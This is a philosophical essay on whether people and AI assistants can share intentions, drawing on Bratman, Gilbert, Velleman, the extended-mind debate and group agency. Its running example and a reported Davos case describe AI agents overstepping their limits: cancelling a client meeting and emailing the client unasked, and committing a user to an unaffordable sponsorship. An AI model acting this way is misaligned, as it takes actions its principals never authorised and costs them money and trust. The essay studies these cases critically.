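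For openness, Bratman requires only that each party can find out about the other's intentions from evidence. An agent that writes out its plan before acting gives its user more evidence than many colleagues do. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added numbers, its explanation did not match the method it had used, so a written plan may leave out what really guided the agent. The agent knows only as much about the manager's intentions as she has told it or it can read in her calendar.

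The remaining condition is that each intends that *we* do it. The agent can intend a clear week by the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, while Keshet would say it can't intend anything. Even if it intends a clear week, it may not intend that it and the manager clear it together. Ludwig describes a case of Searle's in which Smith pours the ingredients for a hollandaise sauce while Jones stirs. If Jones has merely noticed the pouring and taken advantage of it, they aren't making the sauce together. Similarly, the agent might treat the manager's answers as just more facts about the calendar.

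Bratman's luggage example suggests a way to check whether the agent shares the manager's intention. Suppose the manager says she will phone the client about one of the clashes, and then forgets. A partner who intends that *we* clear the week has a reason to remind her, whereas a system only working through its own list does not. A reminder the designers had scheduled for ten o'clock would be weak evidence of a shared intention. The evidence would be stronger if the agent reminded her only when the call still mattered to the result, and offered to help if she was stuck.

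Gilbert's disjunction criterion allows two hikers to share an intention that neither of them personally has. If that is right, an AI assistant's lack of personal intentions needn't prevent it from sharing one with a person. It would still have to be able to enter a joint commitment, which seems to be the requirement it is least able to meet.

### If you settle your part, how can I intend what we do?

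Before philosophers asked about machines, they saw a difficulty in the idea that two people can each intend what they do together. To intend something is to settle it. In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) considers two people who decide to lift a heavy sofa. If you and I are those people, I can settle whether I lift my end, but whether the sofa leaves the ground also depends on you. If I have settled that we will lift it, I seem to have left you nothing to decide, and if you have settled it too, there is "more discretion than there is to go around".

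Velleman's solution is that we settle what we will do by making a single statement together. I say "I will if you will", you say the same, and our words combine into "We will". For Velleman this is literally one intention with two owners. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) compares this to the way siblings share a parent. The intention needn't be in anybody's head, because on the view Velleman adapts from Searle, an intention is a representation that causes an action by representing itself as causing it. A spoken statement can therefore function as an intention, as when a man says from his armchair "I'm going out for a walk" and gets up partly because he would otherwise have said something false.

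Roth objects that if my intention depends on yours and yours depends on mine, then mine depends on itself and neither of us has settled anything. Putting the condition inside the intention, so that I intend that we walk so long as you intend it too, doesn't help. Roth compares this to intending to give someone $1,000 so long as I don't snap my fingers in the next minute, which I can get out of just by snapping them. Similarly, I can drop my intention to walk, and you will then drop yours, so I was never committed to anything.

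Bratman's answer relies on the persistence condition. If I can be confident that you will intend the trip as long as I do, and that we will then go, my intention can settle the matter without taking the decision away from you. Velleman accepts in a footnote that this reply succeeds. Roth doesn't claim to refute it, but he criticizes a simpler version in which I just predict what you will do. Suppose I know you would never get round to joining a demonstration, so I arrange lunch and a film nearby with a gap in between, expecting you to join in when we come across it. I have used you more than acted with you. Relying on prediction is also circular, because to predict that your intention will succeed, I have to predict that I will form mine, which leaves me nothing to decide. Roth himself suggests that people can sometimes act directly on each other's intentions, because one has the authority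 to settle what the other does.

Most of this trouble disappears when one partner is built to comply. Velleman remarks that a boss can decide what "we" will do if the subordinate will do whatever he is told. The manager is in much the same position. She can intend that she and the agent will clear the week, and predicting the agent's behaviour doesn't slight it. But for Velleman, people share an intention only if they take part as equals in forming and maintaining it. Bratman's theory, too, is meant for cases where neither party has authority over the other, such as a duet, not an orchestra with a conductor. An agent's compliance therefore makes it harder to count the agent as a party to the manager's intention.

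The agent does what she says, but she says very little about the means. On Tuesday she settled that the overlaps would be removed, and the agent settled which meeting to give up. Velleman thinks nothing is puzzling about two parties settling different questions in pursuit of the same goal, but he doesn't think they share an intention. This seems to describe ordinary delegation well.

Thursday is a little different, because the manager and agent sometimes settled the same question in conversation. If the agent writes "I'll move the review if you call the client" and she replies "Fine", the exchange looks like the kind Velleman has in mind, and the words affect what the agent does next. His account of shared intention may be the most favourable to AI agents, since it allows an intention to consist of text. But he counts such a representation as an intention only if a desire for its fulfilment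 helped to cause it. The man in the armchair gets up because he cares about not having spoken falsely. It is as hard to say whether an agent has anything comparable as it is to say whether it has intentions at all.

### The junior partner

Perhaps an AI assistant need not be either a full partner or a tool. *Quasi-Sociality* (Strasser and Schwitzgebel, 2023) explores the idea that some dealings with language models fall in between, and that future models might be junior participants in "asymmetric joint actions".

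Strasser and Wilby argue for this middle position in more detail in *The AI-Stance*. They conclude that some machines have "minimal agency", and that the two parties to a joint action can be held to different requirements. Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a single intention without a whole network of beliefs. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, for example, you have to know that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to join in activities with others long before they have such a network, if they ever do. They add that Davidson's view makes it hard to explain how a child could gradually become able to have intentions. They also respond to Searle's claim that intentions are biological, suggesting that there may be ways of being an agent other than the way living things do it.

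On Strasser and Wilby's account, the machine may be highly expert at working out how to reach a goal, but it can't compare goals or reconsider them, because the goal comes from the designer or the user. Among people, someone who is good at judging goals is usually good at choosing means too, whereas a person working with a machine may set the goal herself and defer to the machine completely on the means. Strasser and Wilby accept that this falls short of full collaboration, in which both parties intend the goal. They point out that two people making hollandaise aren't truly collaborating if one of them is doing it at gunpoint.

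This fits the manager and her agent rather well, and it explains why "tool" sounds wrong for something that proposes moving the budget review to Wednesday. But ends and means aren't so easy to separate. On Tuesday, the means the agent chose defeated the manager's purpose in clearing the week. A partner that deals only with means can't notice when this happens, so Strasser and Wilby's division of labour is likely to cause such accidents.

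Strasser and Wilby's description of the machine is also out of date. They expected that evaluating ends would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Yet GPT-4 refused to translate instructions for making explosives, which is at least a crude response to the translation's purpose. They could fairly reply that GPT-4 was applying a standard its developers had fixed, but an agent that can decline a request on such grounds takes some account of ends.

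Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, classify the same cases differently. In *coordination*, a person and a machine pursue separate goals while taking account of each other. In *collaboration*, they have a common goal, which the person sets, and people have anticipated everything the machine might do. The calendar agent falls under *cooperation*, which is like collaboration except that people haven't anticipated everything the machine might do. Schmidt and Loidolt distinguish all three from *social partnership*, which requires a partner one could treat as an end in itself. They insist that a machine can't meet this requirement just by seeming like a partner to its user.

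They also notice that robotics researchers nearly always use Bratman's account of joint action, probably because engineers can model it as an exchange of information. They suspect the rival accounts require conscious experience. If so, an engineer who shows that a robot meets Bratman's conditions has shown something real about coordination, but has tested the robot against the account that is easiest to satisfy.

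### Is the cooperation an illusion?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, rejects the idea that people and today's agents really share plans. Agents adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of a long exchange. Yao thinks these behaviours mimic Bratman's conditions and create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Users then trust the agent and check it less, as they might with a competent colleague. The danger comes when the agent's course departs from the plan that the user believes they share. (Yao's purpose is to work out who should be liable for the harm.)

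One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman and the agent were both working on getting him to Davos, but a person who shared that plan would have wanted to know what he could afford.

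The best reply to Yao is that the coordination is real. The week did get cleared on Thursday, through a series of adjustments on both sides. Bratman identifies shared intentions by what they do, such as coordinating people's actions and giving them a framework for bargaining over the details, and he allows that different mechanisms could do these things. If a person and an agent reliably achieve the same coordination, we can reasonably ask what is missing. Yao answers that AI systems have no we-intentions, no commitments governed by norms and no genuine common knowledge, but offers little argument for this beyond citing a 2004 work, written long before agents like these existed.

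Yao could point to the word "reliably" in response. Bratman's partners are rationally committed, so if one knowingly undermines the trip, the other can accuse him of inconsistency. But when the agent bought the sponsorship, Heyneman could only discover that it had never been keeping to a budget. I think "illusion" is too strong for Thursday but fits Davos, where the user seems to have assumed that limits he never mentioned would restrain the agent as they would a friend. A user can avoid that specific mistake by knowing what the agent can and can't see.

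### Can an assistant owe anyone anything?

Gilbert's criteria lead to a different objection, which would remain even if agents coordinated perfectly. The manager and the agent can't owe each other their parts in the work, and the agent can't release her from hers. If she loses interest after the second clash and closes her laptop, nobody is entitled to tell her that she can't decide alone to stop. If the agent stops, she may get angry at it, but any claim she has will be against the company that sold it.

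A designer could make the agent protest that "we hadn't finished", or refuse to close the task until she gave a reason, but she would still do it no wrong by ignoring the protest. Schmidt and Loidolt similarly argue that a machine without feelings and desires could reproduce the outward signs of a commitment but not the inner promise that goes with it in people.

Bratman has the best reply, that a shared intention doesn't need obligations. He imagines two fans of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, who each announce "no obligations" and then sing a duet. They are plainly singing together. Similarly, a cellist in a string quartet keeps time with the viola because she intends that the quartet play the piece, and this explains the coordination whether or not she also owes it to anyone. Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations, but thinks these come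 from promises, reliance and ordinary morality.

Gilbert can answer that the duet singers made a side agreement to act as though they had no obligations, which makes sense only because they would otherwise have had some. This answer does not apply to the agent, which never had any obligations to set aside.

Defenders of the middle position can also point to small children. A three-year-old who wanders off halfway through baking a cake with a parent hasn't broken a commitment in Gilbert's demanding sense, yet most parents would say they had been baking together. If that counts as a lesser kind of joint action, software may be capable of a lesser kind too. The comparison is imperfect, because the child wants a cake and will grow into someone who can make promises. But it does show that the obligation criterion may exclude too much, even if it works for adults.

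### Tuesday again

However this dispute turns out, cancelling the client meeting was not a joint achievement, even if the agent has intentions and shared the manager's intention to clear the week. On Bratman's account, partners intend to act through plans that mesh, and cancelling the meeting clashed with the manager's plan to see the client. If the manager and the agent had a joint commitment of Gilbert's kind, it was to clear the week, and the agent never proposed doing that by cancelling the meeting. Any we-intention the manager had was also about clearing the week. Moving the budget review to Wednesday is a better candidate for a joint achievement, since the agent suggested it, the manager agreed, and it fitted her other plans.

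## Can the assistant be part of the person's own mind?

Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper doesn't share an intention with the paper. She does the calculation herself, by writing it out. If an AI assistant could work for its user in the same way, there would be no second party to share an intention with, and whatever the assistant contributed would be the user's own. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that things outside a person's head can be part of her mind.

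### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 300 milliseconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, they ask, why shouldn't the button's? Under their parity principle, a process in the world is part of someone's thinking if it would count as part of her thinking had it happened in her head.

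Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. They think that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They consider it needlessly complicated to say instead that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, just as it would be to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

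Without limits, this view would imply that people believe far too much. A tourist who checks a guidebook once doesn't already believe everything in it. Clark and Chalmers therefore list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and it is in the notebook because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally. Later writers often shorten the list to reliability, access and trust.

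### From beliefs to intentions

Clark and Chalmers argue mainly about beliefs, but their argument applies at least as well to intentions. If intentions are defined by their role in planning, they could be anywhere they can play that role. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink similarly suggest in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* that tools can be part of how a person uses the skills that Bratman associates with human agency, such as planning and self-regulation. For example, people use an app to set exercise goals and keep to them.

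If the calendar agent is part of the manager's mind in this way, its rule of keeping the larger meeting was her rule, and she intended to cancel the client meeting even though she had never thought of doing so. We would no longer need to ask whether software can have its own intentions or share a person's.

But much of what happens in a person's mind isn't an intention. A man driving to a friend's house on Saturday may turn off towards his office out of habit. The habit is surely part of his mind, yet he didn't intend to go to the office. Suppose the manager had absent-mindedly followed the rule about larger meetings herself and deleted the client meeting. She would have called it a slip. By the parity principle, the agent's deletion would then also be her slip, not something she intended.

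On the extended mind view, if the manager relies on her calendar as Otto relies on his notebook, the entry for the client meeting was part of her intention to see the client. By deleting it, the agent removed part of that intention, although she also remembered the meeting herself. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

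### A notebook that fills itself in

Otto's notebook stays as he left it, whereas an AI assistant generates new material, changes with updates and belongs to a company. These differences matter more for some of the conditions than others.

A manager who runs her whole week through an agent probably consults it at least as often and as easily as Otto consults his notebook. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting, a description that now fits many people. But the address was in Otto's notebook before he looked, whereas a language model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and may be different the next time. So the assistant usually contains nothing that the user could already have believed or intended. Stored instructions are an exception. If the manager tells the agent never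 to move a client without asking, and the agent saves this in a file that it reads every morning, there is as much reason to count that line as part of her mind as anything in Otto's notebook.

Trust is a more awkward condition to apply to an AI assistant. Otto can safely accept what he reads in his notebook without checking because he wrote it. A user who checks all of an assistant's suggestions would fail the condition, while one who accepts them all would meet it, so the least careful users would have the most extended minds.

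Gertler's draft paper *The Narrow Mind* takes this to an extreme. She imagines Elsa, who wants to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs and gives control of her thoughts to a demon that she wrongly takes to be virtuous. The demon is always there, Elsa needn't decode its messages, and she can't help believing them. She may never have accepted the particular beliefs, but she agreed to let the demon choose them, which Gertler thinks could satisfy even the fourth condition. The demon would then be part of Elsa's mind, although Elsa would surely regard it as an outside force. Clark and Chalmers could reply that accepting the demon isn't the same as accepting each belief. That seems right, but it also excludes much of what AI assistants do from the person's mind, including the agent's rule about larger meetings, which the manager never accepted.

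Updates cause a different problem. Clowes and colleagues describe a person who spends weeks learning a complicated app, until it becomes part of how she thinks, and then finds that an update has changed how to reach the functions she relies on. They quote an argument by Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo that, if we take the extended mind strictly, modifying such a tool is comparable to modifying a brain, so the manufacturer needs the user's informed consent. It is hard to insist on consent for every update. When an app gives a wrong fact about women's basketball, its user presumably expects the company to correct it without asking her. She might want to be asked before an update changes how her calendar agent weighs clients against colleagues.

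An assistant that learns from its user can also keep acting on her old habits after she decides to change them. In another example from Clowes and colleagues, someone starts a diet, but an assistant that has learned her old habits keeps showing her takeaway offers, and a pizza arrives unexpectedly. The assistant's prediction is still based on her old intention. It is like a version of Anscombe's detective who lists what the shopper usually buys and also puts those things in the basket.

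Clark is still sympathetic to the idea of extending minds with AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is our basic nature to build thinking systems that combine biological and non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right, thinking with an AI assistant is natural, but that doesn't settle which assistants, used in which ways, become part of a person's mind.

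### One extended person or two collaborators

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, use notation to distinguish several ways of working with AI. In A[E], a tool, E, extends the abilities of a person, A, whom we still treat as a single individual. A + E is a collective, which is closer to the subject of distributed cognition, the study of thinking done by a whole system of people and instruments. In A ← E, the tool has replaced the person. A tool counts as an extender only if the person works closely with it and loses the whole benefit without it. She may lose even more if her own skills have decayed while she relied on it.

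Hernández-Orallo and Vold illustrate this with translation. Someone who sends a novel to a machine translator and gets back a finished text has outsourced the work. But a person who knows a little of both languages can use the translator interactively, learning where it fails and correcting sentences that make no sense. She may then produce a better translation than she or the translator could alone, and they regard her as an extended person. If she learns the translator's methods and no longer needs it, she has internalised them, and her mind no longer extends beyond her head.

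Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that E's lack of autonomy is crucial to calling this extension rather than collaboration. That puts the calendar agent outside A[E]. On Tuesday the manager gave it a week's schedule to sort out and came back to the result, much like the person with the novel. On Thursday they worked together closely, but the agent made its own proposals and revised its own plan, so A + E describes them better. Software that suggests the next few words of an email is a much better candidate for A[E]. A programmer whose coding assistant offers both suggestions and an autonomous mode might move between the two categories by changing a setting.

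A defender of the extended mind could object that brains also do things unasked, as when a forgotten name comes to mind. But the person can decide whether to use the name, whereas the calendar agent emailed the client on its own. Perhaps the autonomy that matters is acting on ideas without going through the person, rather than producing them unasked.

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, draws the boundary less strictly. He sees AI as extending human action because it helps to realise human purposes, and he rejects the views that it is just a tool or that it is like a human being. His account fits the calendar agent's work in general, since the purpose was always the manager's. It doesn't explain what happened on Tuesday, when the agent pursued her purpose by means she would have rejected.

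The classification can also be convenient for companies. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that manufacturers may put responsibility on the user, as software licences usually do, and that companies may prefer extended humans for jobs where the rules forbid autonomous systems. An employee who clicks "approve" all day without reading would be classified as A[E], but the actual arrangement would be closer to A ← E.

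### Between intended and extended

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that generative AI needs its own category. Earlier theories of extended cognition assumed that only the person generates anything, which isn't true when someone uses a language model. Theories of social cognition assume a second autonomous agent, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo don't think AI systems are autonomous agents.

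Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo start with a conversation at a conference. Someone says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is "too ...", and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker repeats it and carries on. The speaker did hold that opinion, though the colleague supplied the word for it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call such cases "midtended", between intended and extended. Midtention takes place when what a generative system produces becomes a constituent part of a person's intentional creation of something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author.

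They describe these cases along two dimensions. Width is how much the system takes into account, and depth is how finely its contributions mix with the person's. For writing, the levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | Width: what the system takes into account | Depth: what the system contributes at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The last word | A finished text |
| 1 | The last sentence | A sentence or paragraph |
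| 2 | The whole text so far, with notes | A word |
| 3 | Other relevant documents | A letter, or another detail below the writer's notice |
| 4 | Everything the writer has ever written or read | A movement of the body, as with a prosthesis |
| 5 | | Activity in the brain |

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give code completion as a case where midtention is already partly real. Suppose a programmer is writing a function to delete old files. She types a few characters, and the editor suggests a continuation. She presses Tab to accept it, types a little more and accepts again. The contributions are small, so the depth is about level 2, and the width depends on whether the software uses only the current file or the whole project. If she asked a chatbot for the entire function and pasted it in, that would be a conversation on their account, however much information about her the chatbot had, and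 so would delegating a week's appointments to an agent. So midtention applies best where a person accepts many small contributions quickly, which is also where they have the least time to think about each one.

### When does a suggestion become one's own?

Suppose the editor's suggestion selects files by the date they were last opened, not the date they were last changed, and the programmer presses Tab. Did she intend to use the date last opened?

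Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that people can make a suggestion their own for different reasons. It might be what a person was about to type, or what she would have found with a little research. She might also adopt it out of trust, laziness or fear that her own work would be worse. In the first case, she already had the intention and the software only saved her some typing. In the second, if she reads the suggestion, sees why the suggested date is better and keeps it, she has formed an intention on the spot. It doesn't matter that the idea came from software, just as it wouldn't matter if it had come from a colleague.

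If she instead accepted the line out of laziness, pressing Tab without reading it, she intentionally finished the line but didn't intentionally choose the date last opened. If someone asked why she chose that date, she would say she didn't know she had. If she accepted the line out of fear, whether she intended to use that date depends on what she understood. A nervous beginner might read the line, see what it does and keep it only because she assumes the software's choice is better than her own. She still intends to use that date, and she has a reason, though a poor one.

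What she does next is better evidence of whether the choice is hers than the keystroke is. An intention guides further planning, so if she writes a test that relies on the date last opened, or objects when a colleague changes it, she has made the choice her own. She could also make it her own an hour later, when she finally reads the line. If somebody could swap the two dates without her noticing or caring, there is little reason to call the choice hers.

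Feeling like the author of a choice is weaker evidence. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who wears AI glasses and can't decide on a wine. The glasses have recorded what she is about to eat and the wine list, and the software has data on her tastes. At the right moment, a voice whispers "Txakoli Generative", a wine whose maker has paid for promotion. She might well have picked it herself had she noticed it on the list, but the same could be true of two other wines. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that a sense of authorship doesn't guarantee authenticity, partly because users can't usually tell whether a company has tuned the system to their aims or to its own. It is therefore risky to include that sense in the definition of midtention, since the timing of the whisper may be what makes the diner feel that she chose the wine.

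### More responsible, or less

A tool can also affect whether its user can be held responsible at all. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) use three conditions for being a moral agent. The person must be able to choose freely, to use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and to be motivated and able to act on her conclusion. They imagine a device to help with each condition. Mari has a severe personality disorder that prevents her from choosing freely, and a smart shirt helps her control her impulses. Riku often doesn't notice when he has upset someone, until he gets a helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices. Lisa is too depressed to do what she knows she should, and a "motivation pump" recommends good times to act and releases chemicals that improve her mood. With these devices, all three become responsible in situations where it would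 previously have been unfair to blame them.

Other devices have the opposite effect. Jari's memory aid gives him vivid memories of things that never happened, so he deliberates from false premises. Sari leaves hard moral decisions to a device and loses the motivation to act on its advice, which doesn't feel like hers. Reko's case is closest to the office manager's. His app plans his day, drafts his messages and tells him which tasks to drop. At first it helps, but eventually his choices come from the app and he no longer controls them. He could stop using it, but by then he may have lost the ability to plan for himself. People in medicine also worry about this kind of over-reliance.

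Telakivi and colleagues notice that we treat the two groups differently. We readily call Mari and her shirt together a moral agent, but we would call Reko a moral agent whom his app is holding back. They defend this difference by distinguishing what makes up a thinking system from what makes up an agent. Reko's app may be as much a part of his thinking as the shirt is of Mari's. But if we identify a moral agent by the capacities that make someone a moral agent, then the shirt is part of the agent and the app is not.

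This is a reasonable way to talk, but it means we can't work out who is responsible by first asking whether a device is part of the person. We have to know what the device does for her capacities before we can say whether it is part of her.

Clowes and colleagues give an example that seems to show the opposite. Janet, a recruitment consultant, relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is only a tool, we focus on its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and she seems to be responsible for them. Yet we wouldn't automatically blame Janet for a hidden bias in her brain. We would ask whether she could have noticed it and what she had done to check, and we can ask the same questions about bias in the software.

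### Coupling and consciousness

Many philosophers reject the extended mind because they think it confuses affecting a mind with being part of one. The rival view, embedded cognition, holds that tools can greatly improve thinking, but the thinking still goes on inside the head. Gertler points out that taking away Otto's notebook would change what he does, but so would taking away the sidewalk, and nobody thinks the sidewalk is part of his mind.

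Clark and Chalmers have a good reply. Otto doesn't treat the sidewalk as he treats the notebook. He has accepted the information in the notebook and acts on it as other people act on their memories. Their case therefore depends on what the notebook does for Otto as well as on his close connection to it. The reply works less well for the calendar agent. The agent's rule about larger meetings greatly affected the manager's week, but she had never treated the rule as anything like her own plan.

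Gertler also argues that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour only through what he consciously comes to believe when he reads it. If he misread 51st Street as 53rd, he would walk to 53rd. The same is presumably true of Inga's memory, and Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts that Otto's notes and stored memories play relevantly similar roles. But she concludes that neither is strictly part of the mind, which consists only of experiences and of attitudes that are conscious at the time. This is hard to accept for intentions, which are useful because they last while people think about other things. On Gertler's view, the manager's intention to see the client would be strictly mental only when she was thinking about it. Gertler can say that the intention was mental in a secondary sense the rest of the time, because it could become conscious, but then the secondary sense is the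 one that matters for planning.

A simpler objection is that Otto is conscious and his notebook isn't. Clark and Chalmers are willing to accept that conscious experience occurs only in the head. They reply that much of the mind's work, such as retrieving memories and processing language, isn't conscious either, and that Otto's notes are at least as available to his consciousness as many of Inga's memories are to hers. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker applies the objection to intention. According to the forum post *re technology and the future of persons by lynne rudder*, she holds that the only person here is "Unextended Otto", with or without the notebook, because intent begins in his body. Clark and Chalmers could agree that his desire to see the exhibition begins there and still say that the notebook holds a belief he needs to act on that desire.

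Otto reads his notebook before he goes anywhere, but Gertler asks what would follow if mental states outside his head could produce behaviour without his becoming conscious of them. If he programmed a robot with the information from his notebook, and that information made the robot move, its movements would seem to be Otto's behaviour. If the information made the robot hit Otto's knee so that his leg shot out, even the kick would be something he did. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the extended mind could require that a person be aware of whatever a tool contributes before it counts as her action. Code completion meets this requirement whenever the programmer reads the grey text before pressing Tab. The calendar agent didn't meet it on Tuesday, because the manager knew nothing about the cancellation until the client wrote back.

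## Can the intention belong to the human-AI team as a whole?

If the manager and her agent are two parties rather than one extended person, perhaps the pair had an intention that neither had alone. A company can adopt a policy that few of its staff would have chosen, and people still say the company intends to carry it out. On this view, the team might have intended to cancel the client meeting even though the manager didn't.

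### How a cockpit remembers

Groups of people and instruments can do mental work that no member does alone. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, describes how the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized airliner, prepares to land. He had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly without losing lift, the crew extends slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight that day. Extending the flaps too early strains them, so the crew has to time each change fairly precisely.

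About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers on the edge of an airspeed dial, called speed bugs, to those speeds. As the plane slows and the needle approaches a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap or slat setting, and the other pilot moves the handle.

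By then neither pilot has to recall the number 227, only to see that the needle is close to a marker. Hutchins points out that speed bugs, though usually called a memory aid, don't improve the pilots' own memories. The larger system that remembers the speeds consists of two people, a booklet, two dials and some spoken words. By "memory" he means that the system creates a record inside itself, saves it and later uses it to organise what happens. Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh argue more generally that whether something is part of a cognitive process depends on how the parts work together, not on whether they are in the same place.

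The system also gives the crew several chances to catch a mistake. The card shows the weight as well as the speeds, so either pilot can spot a wrong card by comparing its weight with the display a few inches above. Before landing, each pilot checks the bugs against the card and the other pilot's dial.

The manager and her agent had no such check on Tuesday. A "do not move" mark on the client meeting would have worked rather like a speed bug.

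### From remembering to intending

Hutchins's claim that the cockpit remembers doesn't imply that it intends anything. The card, which he describes as a memory of a decision the crew made earlier, resembles an intention in one way. Like one of Bratman's plans, it saves the crew from having to decide again when they are busy. But a record of a decision isn't a commitment to it. If the crew has to divert to another airport, the pilots, unlike the card, tend to resist the change and help work out a new plan.

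We don't need a goal that belongs to the cockpit to explain the landing, because both pilots intend to land and their intentions explain it. One could say that the cockpit has some goals already, since one of the bugs shows the speed that the automatic throttle is set to hold, much as a thermostat has a target temperature. But a team has an intention of its own only if we need the team's goal to explain what it does and can't replace that goal with the goals of its members.

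### The case for group agents

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some groups pass this test, building on *Group Agency* (2011), his book with Philip Pettit. He thinks firms, courts and states are organised well enough to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. Anthony Quinton had dismissed talk of group attitudes as metaphor. In his example, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most industrial workers are. List thinks Quinton may be right about the working class but is wrong about the more organised groups.

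List's argument that some groups are agents has two premises. The first is that social scientists can't explain what certain groups do without treating them as agents, as when economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit. The second is that if we can't explain something's behaviour without supposing that it has some property, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, which is also why physicists believe in forces. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians who accidentally cause a stampede. It also doesn't cover two people who share an intention to carry furniture downstairs, because the agents are still the two individuals.

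The first premise is the most doubtful, since an economist with enough time might explain the firm's prices by what each manager wanted. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions. List answers this doubt partly with a voting puzzle often called the discursive dilemma.

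### A vote on a prescription

Suppose a hospital lets a doctor, a pharmacist and an AI model decide together whether to give a patient an antibiotic. They agree to give it if and only if the patient has a bacterial infection and the drug is safe with her other medicines.

| | Bacterial infection? | Safe with her other medicines? | Give the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
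| AI model | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the hospital's rule, the three team members vote on the first two questions, and those answers determine the third. Both votes go two to one in favour, so the team gives the drug, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. In List's own example, three judges vote on three questions about a breach of contract. The court's answers imply that the defendant is liable, although each judge thinks the defendant is not.

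The hospital could have the team vote only on whether to give the drug, and the patient wouldn't get it. But if her daughter asked why not, the team would have no good answer, because most of its members think the patient has an infection and most think the drug is safe. Changing the rules can't entirely remove the problem. List reports a general result that a democratic group can't always follow its majority on several connected questions and still be consistent. So we can't always find out what a group thinks about a question by counting its members' opinions.

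The AI model and the pharmacist were against giving the drug, yet the patient wouldn't have received it without both of their votes. The doctor and the pharmacist disagreed about whether it was safe, so the model's vote settled that question in the drug's favour. The pharmacist's vote settled the question of infection in the same way.

The team's verdict starts as a judgement, and becomes more like an intention if it guides what the team does next. For example, the team might schedule a blood test for the third day, rule out a new painkiller that interacts with the antibiotic, and refuse to reopen the question until there are new results. The verdict also has to be binding to be the team's intention. If the doctor must sign the prescription and is free to refuse, the verdict is only advice, and the intention to give the drug is the doctor's.

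The AI model in this example doesn't need to have intentions. It only has to answer yes or no, and the procedure turns the votes into a decision. This helps the case that a team could intend something even if its software can't. But the hospital could equally give a vote to a laboratory test, and nobody would call the test a member of the team. Perhaps the model is just an instrument whose answer two people have agreed to follow when they disagree.

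### Mixed groups

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further by treating group agents as a special case of AI, one that runs on people instead of electronics. He thinks agency can have biological, electronic or social "hardware", and expects new technology to blur the boundaries between them. This suggests that a group made up of both people and software could be an agent too, although List mainly compares groups of people with AI systems that work on their own. He notes that people *make up* a group, whereas they usually only *cause* an AI system to exist, by designing it or putting it into operation. People are related to the hospital team in both ways, since the doctor is part of it and other people built the model.

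It is harder to show that a human-AI team could be to blame. List holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. Some philosophers have suggested that people and machines can form "hybrid agents" that meet such conditions as a whole, and that the machine bears some responsibility for its part.

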